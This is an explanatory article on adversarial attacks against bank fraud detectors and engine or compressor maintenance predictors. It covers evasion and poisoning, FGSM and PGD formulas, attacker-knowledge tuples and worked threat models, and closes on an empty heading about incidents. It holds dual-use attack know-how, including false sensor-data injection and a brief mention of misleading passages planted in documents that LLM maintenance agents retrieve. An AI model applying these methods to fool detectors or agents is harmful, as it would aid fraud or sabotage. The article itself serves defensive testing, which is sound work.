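# Adversarial attacks on fraud detection and predictive maintenance models: threat models, testing and defence

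## How fraud detectors and maintenance predictors work, and how a model is attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a machine-learning model go wrong, and how to stop them. Much of the early work concerned image recognition, where researchers found that changes invisible to the eye could make a model mislabel a picture. Fraud detection and predictive maintenance are two industrial uses where somebody may have a motive to try the same thing. A fraud detector scores each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent. A maintenance predictor uses sensor readings from a machine to estimate when a part will fail or which fault it has. Global card fraud losses reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests financial models against altered records.

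In both fraud detection and predictive maintenance, several processing steps lie between what an outsider can change and the numbers that enter the model. Much of the difficulty of attacking these systems and testing them properly comes from those steps.

### A bank transfer, from raw fields to label

Suppose a customer sends €900 late one evening to an account she has never paid before. The bank records the transfer as a row of raw fields: her customer number, the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and its country, her device's network address, and a session number. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses data with these fields from about a million real transfers from one banking group.

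The raw row is not much use by itself, since €900 is routine for one customer and very odd for another. So the bank computes aggregated features, which are model inputs built from several past transactions. If the customer made four transfers totalling €340 in the preceding week, the new payment brings her seven-day count to 5, her seven-day sum to €1,240 and her seven-day mean to €248. The bank computes similar counts and sums for the last hour, day and month, and can repeat them per recipient, country or network address. Other columns record whether the recipient is new and how far the amount is from her usual mean. The time of day also needs converting, and Carminati and colleagues turned it into a point on a circle so that 23:00 and midnight lie close together.

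This step matters for security because a customer, or a thief using her account, can submit only the raw row. Changing the amount also changes the sum, the mean and the distance from the mean. An attacker who works out the ideal values for the aggregated features may therefore find that no payment would produce them.

The model then turns the row of features into a score, and the bank needs a cut-off. Carminati and colleagues assumed that staff can inspect about 1% of each month's transactions, so they sorted the transactions by score and treated the top 1% as fraud. This cut-off depends on staffing and on the other transactions in the queue, so the same score may lead to a review in one month and pass in another. Many institutions use two thresholds, as *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes. The system approves payments that score below the lower threshold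 and blocks those above the upper one, and analysts review the rest.

A typical card system has five layers of control, according to *Credit card fraud detection system* in the Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles: checks at the terminal, blocking rules, scoring rules, the machine-learning model, and human investigators. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) separates a real-time check, which must finish within about 100 milliseconds, from a slower check after the payment has gone through, which uses richer features and sends alerts to investigators. To get away with the money, an attacker therefore has to get past other controls as well as the model.

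The label, which records whether the payment was fraud, comes last. In the card system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, investigators blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most blocks came within a week to ten days, and some frauds were discovered only when cardholders reported them weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the gap between a decision and its label the "blind period".

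The delay is short only for payments that raised an alert, because investigators check these quickly. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines a classifier trained on these quick verdicts with one trained on the slower labels for all other payments. Late labels alone only make performance figures out of date, but as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out, the figures become biased when the model's own decisions affect which labels arrive. This is normal in fraud detection, because a fraud that the model misses gets no quick verdict and can stay in the records as a genuine payment until someone disputes it. Deng proves that no procedure relying on matured labels can guarantee the current error rate of automatic decisions without assuming some limit on how far current fraud can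 differ from past fraud, which is the kind of assumption an attacker breaks by changing tactics.

### Why accuracy misleads, and what PR-AUC adds

Fraud typically makes up well under 1% of real card transactions, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*. If 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a program that approves every payment is right 99.8% of the time but catches no fraud.

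The bank now uses a real model, and its staff can review the 100 payments the model ranks highest. On an ordinary day, those 100 include 15 of the 20 frauds. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraud, is 15%, and recall, the share of frauds flagged, is 75%. Then the fraudsters alter their payments, and only 5 frauds reach the top 100. Precision falls to 5% and recall to 25%. Accuracy falls only from 99.1% to 98.9%, even though two thirds of the frauds the bank used to catch now escape.

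PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids this. The curve plots precision against recall at each position as the cut-off moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A value of 1 means that every fraud ranks above every genuine payment. A random ordering gives roughly the share of frauds in the data, here 0.002, which is the baseline for judging any PR-AUC. The better-known ROC curve plots recall against the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged. In the example that share only rises from 0.85% to 0.95%, because genuine payments are so numerous, which is one reason the handbook considers the area under the ROC curve ill-suited to fraud.

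In a study by Carminati and colleagues, a detector already in use at the bank was 98.4% accurate but caught only 11.5% of the frauds, at a precision of 8.5%. Frauds were about 1% of the data, so approving every transaction would have been more accurate. The bank's analysts had chosen the detector's settings and the researchers could not tune them, so this is not a fair picture of the method. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 96.2% of the frauds, yet its accuracy of 99.7% was only 1.3 points higher than the detector's.

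Those frauds were synthetic, written with the help of the bank's experts, and real ones can be much harder to detect. On more than 30 million real card transactions, Nguyen and colleagues' random forest reached a PR-AUC of 0.163 with raw fields only and 0.219 with 13 aggregated features added. PR-AUC also averages over cut-offs that no bank would use, so any test result should include precision and recall at the real review capacity alongside it.

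### Why boosted trees remain common

A decision tree puts a payment through a series of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €500? is the recipient new?) and outputs a number. Boosting adds such trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors the previous ones left. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual software. They are widely used because they are robust, easy to tune, and able to handle mixed kinds of columns and moderate amounts of data, according to *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026). Zeng and colleagues add that deep networks do not consistently beat them on typical tables.

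Gradient-boosted trees no longer have a secure lead on tabular data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares CatBoost with TabPFN-3, a network pre-trained for tables in general, and reports a higher mean area under the ROC curve for TabPFN-3 on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. However, loan default is a different problem from fraud, and its positive cases are usually far more common.

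A tree model's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. The best-known attacks, gradient attacks, follow the slope of a model's output. A tree model gives them no slope to follow, so withstanding one is no evidence that the model is robust. Zeng and colleagues therefore do not count gradient attacks on XGBoost as a test of robustness and instead rely on attacks that query the model.

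### An engine, from sensors to repair

Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) describe the maintenance chain for aircraft engines in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*. Sensors in and around the engine measure temperatures, pressures and rotation speeds, and each operating cycle adds one row of readings. The aircraft stores the rows and sends them to a ground station in batches, which covered 20 cycles each in the paper's experiments. A model at the ground station estimates the remaining useful life (RUL), the number of cycles before failure. If the estimate falls below a safe limit that depends on the manufacturer, the system sends an alert and somebody schedules a repair.

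Mode and colleagues' best model was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. For each estimate of remaining life, it used readings from 21 sensors over the last 80 cycles, or 1,680 readings in total. Its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, was 7.26 cycles, compared with 8.76 and 9.94 for two other kinds of network. RMSE treats early and late errors alike, although an estimate that is too high leaves a failing part in service, while one that is too low only wastes some of a good part's life.

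Other predictors output a fault class, such as "healthy" or the name of a particular fault, which makes them more like fraud detectors. Labels are a problem in maintenance too, because the true RUL becomes known only when a part runs to failure. An operator who replaces the part in time never learns how many cycles it had left.

The main technical difference from banking is that maintenance predictors use a sliding window of sensor readings. With a window of 80 cycles, one false reading stays in the input for 80 successive estimates. False data injection means replacing or shifting sensor readings before they reach the model, whether at the sensor, on the communication link or in the software that processes the data.

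### The attack vocabulary

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that it gives the answer the attacker wants. A poisoning attack adds corrupted examples to the data used to train or retrain a model. A backdoor is a hidden rule planted during training that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular combination of field values. Ordinary test scores don't reveal a backdoor because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

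In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) consider evasion a more pressing danger for banks than poisoning. Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, and each day's payments would far outnumber any that a group of fraudsters could inject. Lunghi and colleagues concede that frequent retraining weakens this argument, since it can give recent data a disproportionate influence.

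Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals. Carminati and colleagues divide this knowledge into five items: the training data, how the bank computes its features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the victim's past transactions. Their grey-box attacker knows how the features are computed and has one month of the victim's history. Their black-box attacker doesn't know the features but has the same month of history and an old set of transactions from the same bank, which is a lot of data for an attacker described as having "zero knowledge". Other papers define the categories differently, so it is safer to compare results by what the attacker had than by the category name.

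An attacker who cannot inspect the real model can train a surrogate model to predict its outputs. Carminati and colleagues call this model an oracle, and Lunghi and colleagues call it a substitute. The attacker may train it on the real model's outputs for many queries or on similar data from elsewhere. Surrogates work because an input that causes an error in one model tends to cause an error in another, a property called transferability.

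The strength of this tendency has to be measured each time. Carminati and colleagues used a simple gradient method to alter frauds until 99.3% of them evaded a neural network. Only 16.1% also evaded a random forest trained on the same data and features. Another forest in the study missed about 4% of unaltered frauds, so the attack did transfer to some extent, but far less than its success against the network would suggest. The test also made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because it altered the aggregated features directly, which an attacker cannot do from a banking app.

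### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box evasion attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Let x be the input, y its correct label, f(x) the model's output, and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input column increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every column by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a fraud, a higher loss means a lower fraud score. Carminati and colleagues give the targeted form, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), t)), which moves the output towards the label t that the attacker wants. With only two classes, both forms give the same step.

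ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. In FGSM it limits each column separately (the L∞ norm); other attacks limit the number of columns changed or the overall distance. Small changes can add up. Take a linear model with 500 columns whose weights average 0.1 in size, and let ε be 0.1. Each column shifts the model's internal sum by about 0.01, and together they shift it by 5, enough to bring a fraud probability of 88% down to 5%.

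FGSM takes one step and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) )

If a column has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. A single step with α = ε is the same as FGSM. PGD usually finds more damaging inputs within the same budget, so resistance to FGSM alone is weak evidence that a model is robust.

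Zeng and colleagues rescale each numerical column to a standard deviation of 1, then apply a PGD variant with ten steps and a budget of ε = 0.1. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of €500, this budget allows a change of up to €50. It has no such meaning for a column that codes card type as 0 or 1, where the attack may produce 0.1, which no valid record contains. They describe the budget as a first stress test, not as a model of what an attack costs.

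### When the output is a number

For a predictor that outputs a fault class, the formulas apply as they stand. A RUL estimate needs two adjustments.

One concerns direction. Models of this kind usually train on squared error, L = (f(x) − y)², whose gradient is 2(f(x) − y) · ∇ₓ f(x). If the model already underestimates the RUL, raising the loss pushes the estimate lower still; if it overestimates, the same formula pushes it higher. If the estimate happens to be exactly right, the gradient is zero and the attack does not start. An attacker who cares about direction therefore drops the loss and follows the output itself:

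x′ = x ± ε · sign(∇ₓ f(x))

The plus sign raises the estimate and makes a failing machine look healthy, which is a suppression attack. The minus sign lowers the estimate and makes a healthy machine look as if it is failing, which is a false-alarm attack. PGD changes in the same way, and its projection step is unchanged.

An attack's success must also be defined differently, because the model predicts a number rather than a class. If the alert limit is 30 cycles, moving an estimate from 25 to 35 cancels a repair, while moving one from 120 to 140 changes no decision, although it adds twice as much error. A test that reports only the rise in RMSE can miss this, so it should also count how many estimates cross the limit and in which direction.

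### Adversarial training

The most widespread defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on deceptive inputs with their correct answers. In its standard form, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ within the budget ε

The developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, adds the altered records to the training batch under their true labels, and updates the model. The developer has to repeat the attack after each update because the update changes which altered records the model gets wrong.

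Lunghi and colleagues call adversarial training "a highly incomplete defense". It hardens a model against the attacks used in training but typically not against other kinds of change. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary records, which affects a bank every day, even when nobody attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it, would pick a kind of change that the training left out. Good results against the same attack and the same ε as in training are therefore only the minimum to expect.

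### The public data

Banks and manufacturers rarely release their records, so researchers reuse the same few datasets. Zeng and colleagues use four financial datasets. The last column of the table below gives the PR-AUC of their small neural network before any attack.

| Dataset | Records | Positive cases | Content | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card data | 284,807 | 0.17% | Real card payments, anonymised | 0.683 |
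| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments | 0.433 |
| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Loans, with default as the positive case | 0.308 |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments | 0.626 |

The PR-AUC values are not comparable across rows because a random ordering scores differently on each dataset. On Lending Club, 0.308 is a modest gain over the random score of 0.20, whereas on the European data the random score is 0.0017 and the model reaches 0.683.

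The Brussels group behind the handbook released the European card data in 2016. The data cover two days of payments, and most columns are mathematical mixtures of the original fields, so outsiders cannot tell whether an altered row would still be a possible payment. The data also contain few frauds. Zeng and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the European test set, and their result of 0.683 has a standard deviation of 0.189 across three runs. IEEE-CIS is much wider, with 392 raw columns, some of them opaque internal risk features. Lending Club covers credit risk and contains no payment fraud, so a result on it is at best indirect evidence about fraud. It is popular in robustness research because its columns follow known rules (the instalment can be calculated from the loan amount, interest rate and term). Sparkov has readable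 fields, but its customers and fraudsters are simulated.

The standard dataset for predictive maintenance is C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated turbofan engine data. Each row has 26 columns: the engine number, the cycle, three operating settings and 21 sensor readings. Its four subsets, FD001 to FD004, differ in operating conditions and kinds of fault. The training engines run until they fail (engine 1 of FD001 lasts 192 cycles), while the test records stop earlier and the model must estimate how many cycles remain. The simulation solves the label problem because every engine's true remaining useful life (RUL) is known, but the engines wear out in a programmed pattern and receive no maintenance.

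## Writing the threat model: who attacks, what they want and what they can change

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a system has to withstand. Every robustness test simulates an attacker with certain abilities, so its result doesn't show how the system would perform against a more capable one. Lunghi and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that banks can misjudge those abilities in either direction. Underestimating the threat leaves a bank open to any effective new attack, while overestimating it leads to unnecessary protection that causes false alarms and makes the bank miss ordinary frauds.

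### The procedure in six steps

1. **Name the attacker and the gain.** "Criminals" is too vague to test against. "A thief with a stolen bank login who wants to move €10,000" is specific enough.
2. **State the wrong decision the attacker wants.** Give the direction of the error and how large it must be to change what staff do.
3. **List the points of access.** These are all the places where this attacker could alter data on its way to the model, the model itself, or the decision after it.
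4. **List what the attacker knows.** Separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the customer or machine.
5. **Mark each input as mutable or immutable.** A mutable feature is one the attacker can change. The institution holds the others, or history has fixed them.
6. **State what feedback each attempt returns and what it costs.** Costs include money, lost access and the risk of arrest.

The order saves work because each answer limits the possible answers to the next step. For example, a thief with a login can usually reach only the payment form, which answers most of step 5.

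For step 2, Carminati and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm. An attack on integrity gets a fraud accepted as genuine. An attack on availability makes the detector useless to the bank's customers and analysts, for instance by causing a flood of false alarms. An attack on confidentiality extracts private data or details of the model. They also ask whether the attacker needs a particular victim or can use anyone. In *FRAUDability* (2023), the attacker looks for the customers whose accounts are easiest to defraud without detection and targets them. Carminati and colleagues chose their victims at random, so their results are averages over customers and can understate the danger from an attacker who picks the most vulnerable.

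### Four kinds of financial attacker

**Account takeover** means a thief makes payments from somebody else's bank account. Carminati and colleagues describe two methods. In the information-stealing scheme, the thief obtains the login and one-time password through phishing or malware, then connects from another device. In transaction hijacking, malware on the victim's own device alters a transfer the victim is making. The network address and session look normal, so features that detect unfamiliar devices don't help. The thief gains the same thing either way, but the two schemes need separate threat models because the suspicious inputs differ.

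**Card fraud** requires less access. In *FRAUD-RLA*, a study of attacks on card-fraud detectors, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that fraudsters can read the victim's past payments. Infecting a victim's device to read them is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, so such an attack is difficult to repeat on a large scale. They also cite earlier evidence that most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new card. The objection is sound for cards but weaker for bank accounts, because anyone who logs in to a banking app can usually see the payment history.

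**Loan applicants** act in their own names and want approval or better terms. According to Zeng and colleagues, a borrower may influence self-reported fields such as income, loan amount, purpose and term, but cannot edit credit-bureau records. Inventing a salary is an attack, but repaying a debt before applying is not, because it makes the applicant a safer borrower.

**Money launderers** want their transfers to raise no alert. They often control the accounts they use, or the people who own them, and may have months to build up a payment history. This gives them far more influence over aggregated features than a thief has in one evening. They also get little feedback, since many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

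Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, uses one threat model for credit decisions, fraud detection and money-laundering checks. The attackers include customers gaming a scorecard, but Baviskar assumes they all know the target model's parameters, gradients and exact output probabilities, which hardly any customer does. Testing under this assumption is useful as a worst case for a neural network, but it does not measure what a loan applicant could achieve.

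### The knowledge tuple

Carminati and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, write their five items of attacker knowledge as a tuple, or ordered list:

Θ = (D, X, f, w, H)

In order, these are the training data, the features and how the bank computes them, the algorithm, the trained parameters and the victim's history. A plain letter means full knowledge, a tilde (H̃) partial knowledge and a hat (D̂) none. The first four items come from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues on attacks in general. The Milan group added H because an attacker who knows the formula for a seven-day sum still needs the last seven days of payments to compute it.

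The scheme yields four attackers:

| Attacker | D: training data | X: features | f: algorithm | w: parameters | H: victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Grey-box | None | Full | None | None | One month |
| Black-box with data | Full | None | None | None | Full |
| Black-box | None | None | None | None | One month |

The white-box attacker could be an intern at the bank who has collected everything about the detection system. Few real attackers have this much access, but the case gives an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do. The "black-box with data" attacker has the bank's own training records but doesn't know how the bank uses them.

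"None" in the training data column means none of the bank's current training data. The attacker still needs other bank records to build a surrogate model. Carminati and colleagues consider this the hardest requirement to meet, because banks rarely release data.

One month of history also gives an attacker few payments to work from. Among customers with more than five payments a month, the average was 18 payments and the median 11. Some of the bank's features, such as the customer's mean payment, are calculated from the whole history, so an attacker with one month can only estimate them.

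Writing out the tuple prevents confusion over labels. The grey-box attacker in *FRAUDability* knows what kind of algorithm the bank uses, while the Milan grey-box attacker does not. The *FRAUDability* scheme also has no separate item for the victim's history.

How much the attacker should be assumed to know is disputed. Security engineers usually assume that secrets will leak, so a system should be safe even if the attacker knows how it works. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues accept this for the general design, including how the bank computes features, but not for the trained weights, which change over time, or the history of every stolen card, which would take too much effort to collect for many attacks. A bank can reasonably test both assumptions, provided it reports the results separately. In the Milan experiments, partial knowledge helped the attacker much less than full knowledge,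 so whether an insider could obtain everything may deserve more attention than the boundary between grey-box and black-box.

### Why a payer cannot set aggregated features at will

The simplest way to record step 5 is a mutability mask, a list with a 1 for every column the attacker may change and a 0 for every other column. Zeng and colleagues multiply the changes at each step of an attack by this mask, which cancels those in columns marked 0. They first decide which of the original fields the attacker can change, then mark the model's columns to match. For example, if the borrower can choose the purpose of a loan, every yes-or-no column that encodes the purpose gets a 1.

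A mask of ones and zeros works poorly for aggregated features. Take again the customer whose four transfers in the past week totalled €340. If a thief now sends a euros from her account, the seven-day features become:

count = 5, sum = 340 + a, mean = (340 + a) / 5

The thief chooses one number, and all three features follow from it. A gradient attack that changes the features directly might set the count to 3, the sum to €1,000 and the mean to €150. No payment can produce that record, because three payments with a mean of €150 add up to €450, and the thief cannot delete the earlier transfers.

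The thief can partly control the count by waiting. If two of the earlier transfers, worth €200 together, drop out of the seven-day window, the count falls to 3 and the sum becomes 140 + a. But the delay gives the customer time to notice the theft, and it also changes the one-day and one-month features. Each fraudulent payment also enters the history and raises the counts for the next one.

Carminati and colleagues regard only the amount and the time as fully under the attacker's control. The recipient must be an account from which the fraudster can collect the money, the system generates a session number for each transaction, and control over the network address depends on the fraud scheme. One of their feature sets turns a payment into 27 columns, 26 of them aggregated. The model receives g(r, H), where r is the raw payment and g is the bank's feature calculation. The attacker can produce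 only the rows that g computes from a permitted r, which are a tiny part of the space that an attack on the 27 columns would search.

A third label, "derived", is therefore useful for columns that change only as a result of something else. Loans have derived columns too. The monthly instalment on a loan of P at a monthly interest rate r over t months is

P · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

For €10,000 at 1% a month, this gives a monthly instalment of €332 over 36 months and €222 over 60. An applicant can lower the instalment by asking for a longer term, but cannot lower it without changing the amount, rate or term.

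Attackers can change some columns in only one direction. Baviskar includes transaction frequency among the features that attackers can manipulate, but a payer can only add payments, not remove earlier ones. The mask should record such limits, because Zeng and colleagues found that the test result depends heavily on whether the attacker can change the columns the model relies on.

It also matters whether the attacker can see the inputs they cannot change. Lunghi and colleagues divide a card transaction into features the attacker controls (x_c), such as the amount; features the attacker knows but cannot change (x_k), such as fixed details of the card; and features the attacker does not know (x_u), such as the card's past transactions. A fraudster with many stolen cards can choose the one whose known details suit the purchase, so a feature that is immutable for one payment may be open to choice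 over a series of payments. The fraudster cannot choose this way using unknown features, such as the average number of recent frauds at a shop's payment terminal, an example from the group's 2023 paper that neither customers nor fraudsters generally know.

### What an attempt returns and what it costs

In *FRAUD-RLA*, every query a card fraudster makes is a real payment with a stolen card, whereas attackers of image classifiers often send thousands of harmless queries before submitting the deceptive picture. The fraudster learns only whether the system accepts or blocks the payment. Because a payment must pass both the fixed rules and the machine-learning model, a refusal does not reveal which of them blocked it.

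Even when a payment is accepted, the fraudster can't be sure it has escaped detection, because investigators may examine it later and block the card, as Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023. Automatic checks limit how often anyone can use a card, and the bank may retrain the model while the fraudster is still learning how it behaves. With unlimited cards, a fraudster could avoid most of these problems by using each one only once. The 2023 paper leaves open how many cards a realistic threat requires, so a threat model should include a figure and the tester should try several.

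A limit on the number of attempts, together with a minimum amount stolen, describes a fraudster better than the usual perturbation budget ε, which does not capture these costs. A fraudster who invents a payment has no original record to stay close to. The payment also does not have to look natural to a human, because investigators see only the few transactions with the highest scores. A small ε may therefore exclude payments that a fraudster would make.

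Attackers also have to weigh the risk of arrest. In the Milan study's black-box tests, the random forest detected between 68% and 93% of the attacks on individual customers, depending on how the attacker divided up the money. Someone who needs only one success may accept those odds, but they are poor for a gang that hopes to repeat the method for years.

### Maintenance: from the sensor to the work order

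An attacker can reach a maintenance system at more points than a payment form. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics* (Mode, 2020) describes a four-layer architecture. Sensors collect measurements, and a computer near the machine (the "edge") cleans them and runs a trained model. The cloud analyses the data in depth, retrains the model and sends it back to the edge. Screens then show the results to an engineer. In many plants, somebody then books the repair in a work-order system.

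The table below follows the data along this chain. The last column is a starting point that each site should check against its own doors, networks and contracts.

| Point of access | What an attacker could change there | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The reading at its source, by replacing or disturbing the device | Insider; repair supplier on a visit; saboteur at an unguarded site |
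| Gateway and its links | All readings that pass through, before the model receives them | Outside saboteur or extortionist who breaks into the network; insider |
| Data store | Past readings, fault labels and future training data | Insider; intruder with a stolen password |
| Cloud model | The model, its settings or its alert limit | Administrator; intruder with the operator's cloud credentials |
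| Work-order system | The repair order itself, whatever the model predicted | Maintenance planner; supplier with an account; extortionist who locks the system |

People other than employees can also gain physical access. *NoiSense* (2017), a study of attacks on industrial sensors, points out that water and power facilities often cover large areas, where an outsider can reach the equipment. Customers can tamper with the smart energy meters in their homes. An attacker can also intercept the link between a sensor and the controller that reads it. Mode and colleagues consider tampering with individual sensors tedious, and Mode's thesis describes the communication links and data-processing programs as easier targets.

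They also distinguish a constrained attacker, who controls a few sensors and part of the network, from an unconstrained one, who controls everything. The attacker in their aircraft example is constrained, with access to 3 of the 21 sensors. Mode considers the cloud less exposed than the sensors and the edge because large providers have their own security. That is reasonable for a break-in at the provider, but the provider's security offers little protection if someone steals the operator's password.

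For each altered sensor, Mode writes the false readings as Z = X + F, where X contains the true readings and F the injected changes. Every value must lie between the sensor's limits, Z_min and Z_max, to pass a simple check for faulty data. The thesis assumes that the attacker knows these limits, since manufacturers print them in data sheets. A range check is therefore a weak defence. However, the false readings need not agree with those from the untouched sensors, so a defender can test for inconsistencies between them.

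The point of access also determines which inputs an attacker can change. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, studied a model that identifies bearing faults from twelve features, most of them calculated from 0.1-second segments of vibration. The simulated attacker injected altered features just before the model and could change each one separately. An attacker at the sensor can change only the vibration signal. The features calculated from it are derived features, like a bank's seven-day mean, and can't all be set independently. For example, the crest factor is the peak divided by the root mean square, so any two of these values determine the third.

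An attacker can also gain knowledge through the same break-in. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's black-box attacker may record the system's communications to collect data similar to the training data, or build a similar machine and measure it. The five-item tuple also applies here if H stands for the machine's earlier readings.

Some newer systems add an entry point outside this chain. *ConfGuard* (2026) concerns maintenance agents that use large language models and look up documents before recommending an action. An attacker who places a misleading passage in those documents may change the decision without touching a sensor. An inventory of only sensor data would miss this route.

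### Why either direction of error can pay

A suppression attack suits a saboteur who wants a breakdown, and perhaps an employee who wants to hide poor work. Mode and colleagues chose it for their aircraft study, in which the attacker aims to delay engine maintenance. They acknowledge that anyone with that much access to an aircraft could attack its navigation or landing systems directly. But they argue that a direct attack is more likely to trigger a defence, while false maintenance data stay within normal ranges and have no immediate effect. The attack is therefore plausible but not necessarily attractive, since the attacker has to wait for the engine to wear out and hope that no inspection finds the damage first.

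*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) lists an airline's losses from false-alarm attacks: flight time, wasted labour and materials, and money spent on extra maintenance. A supplier paid per repair would receive some of that money. A competitor might benefit from the lost production, and an extortionist could threaten to cause false alarms or missed failures until the operator pays.

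*CITADEL* (2026), which concerns the detection of radio jamming on industrial networks, leaves false alarms out of its attack tests on the grounds that operators can limit the rate of alerts, whereas a missed attack may do irreversible physical damage. That ranking is fair where a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of attention. It fits maintenance less well, because one false alarm can stop a production line or ground an aircraft. An attacker could also use false alarms to suppress real warnings, since a limit on alerts may hold back a real one and staff who have seen many false alarms may ignore the next alert.

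*ConfGuard* counts both errors as attacks and adds another goal, which is to make the system hand every case to a human. An attacker who cannot change a decision may still manage this, because the defence passes decisions to a human when it detects a possible attack. A bank could face the same problem if a flood of suspicious payments filled its manual review queue.

### Two complete threat models

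Both examples below are invented. In one, a thief has stolen a customer's bank login and can confirm payments. In the other, an intruder controls a gateway that forwards readings from four of a compressor's ten sensors to a cloud model. The model estimates the compressor's remaining life, and the plant orders a repair when the estimate falls below 30 days.

| Step | Stolen bank login | Compressor gateway |
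|---|---|---|
| Attacker and gain | Thief who wants to move €10,000 to an account under a helper's control | Outside saboteur who wants a breakdown that stops production |
| Wrong decision | The bank scores the transfers below its review cut-off | The model estimates more than 30 days when fewer remain |
| Success | At least €5,000 leaves before the bank blocks the account | No alert until fewer than 5 days remain |
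| Access | Online payment form, from the thief's own device | Gateway software and the four signals passing through it |
| Knowledge | One month of the victim's payments, an old dataset from another bank and a rough idea of the features; not the algorithm or parameters | Recorded gateway traffic and the sensors' ranges; not the algorithm, parameters or alert limit |
| Mutable inputs | Amount, time and number of transfers; network address to some extent | Vibration, bearing temperature, oil pressure and outlet temperature, within sensor limits |
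| Derived inputs | Counts, sums, means and distance from the usual amount | Hourly averages, peaks and trends of the four signals |
| Immutable inputs | Earlier payments, age of the account, the fact that the recipient is new | Six sensors on a separate network, operating hours, inspection reports |
| Feedback | Acceptance or refusal at once, perhaps a block later; never the score | None from the model; perhaps the arrival of a repair crew weeks later |
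| Cost of an attempt | A refusal may end access to the account; risk of arrest | Almost nothing per altered reading; discovery ends the attack |
| Assumed out of reach | Bank staff, training data and the model | Cloud account, work orders and the safety shutdown system |

The row for success defines it as something a tester can count. For the bank, this is the money that leaves before a block, regardless of the average change in score. For the compressor, it is the number of days of warning the plant loses. The last row needs equal care because it contains the assumptions most likely to be false. If the safety shutdown system takes its readings from the same gateway, the intruder may be able to disable the last protection along with the maintenance alert, and the plant needs a different threat model.

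The entries also go out of date. For example, a bank gives fraudsters more feedback when it starts telling customers why it refused a payment. If a plant moves two more sensors to the gateway, attackers have two more inputs they can change. Whoever approves such a change should update the threat model at the same time.

### How the two sectors differ

Payment fraud earns the attacker money directly, and the attacker can reuse a successful method with the next card or account. Tampering with maintenance data earns nothing by itself, so the attacker must want to collect a ransom, win a repair contract, serve a competitor or do harm. Fewer people have such a motive, and a maintenance threat model that doesn't state one may describe an attack that nobody would bother to carry out.

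The number of attempts is harder to compare. A fraudster may be able to try a few dozen payments before running out of cards, and each payment has a separate outcome. An intruder at a gateway can easily alter thousands of readings, but they all belong to one slow attempt because a bearing wears out only once. A failed suppression attack ends with a repair, and the attacker must then wait for the new part to deteriorate.

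Attackers get better feedback in finance, although it is late and incomplete, because a fraudster at least learns whether a payment went through. An outsider who alters sensor readings usually cannot see the model's estimate and has to use a surrogate model or guess. An insider who can open the engineer's screen, however, gets much better feedback than any card fraudster. The screen also helps the defender, because an engineer watching one machine's trend may notice an odd reading, while a bank's investigators never see most payments.

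Fraud detection and predictive maintenance differ most in the consequences of a missed detection. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer or refund a customer, and it can express most of its losses in money. A missed warning on an aircraft engine or a gas compressor can injure people, which can't be undone. A bank may reasonably choose its cut-off by weighing fraud losses against the cost of reviews, but a plant needs a separate limit on how many dangerous failures it will accept, set before anyone calculates an average cost.

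## What recorded incidents show about real attackers

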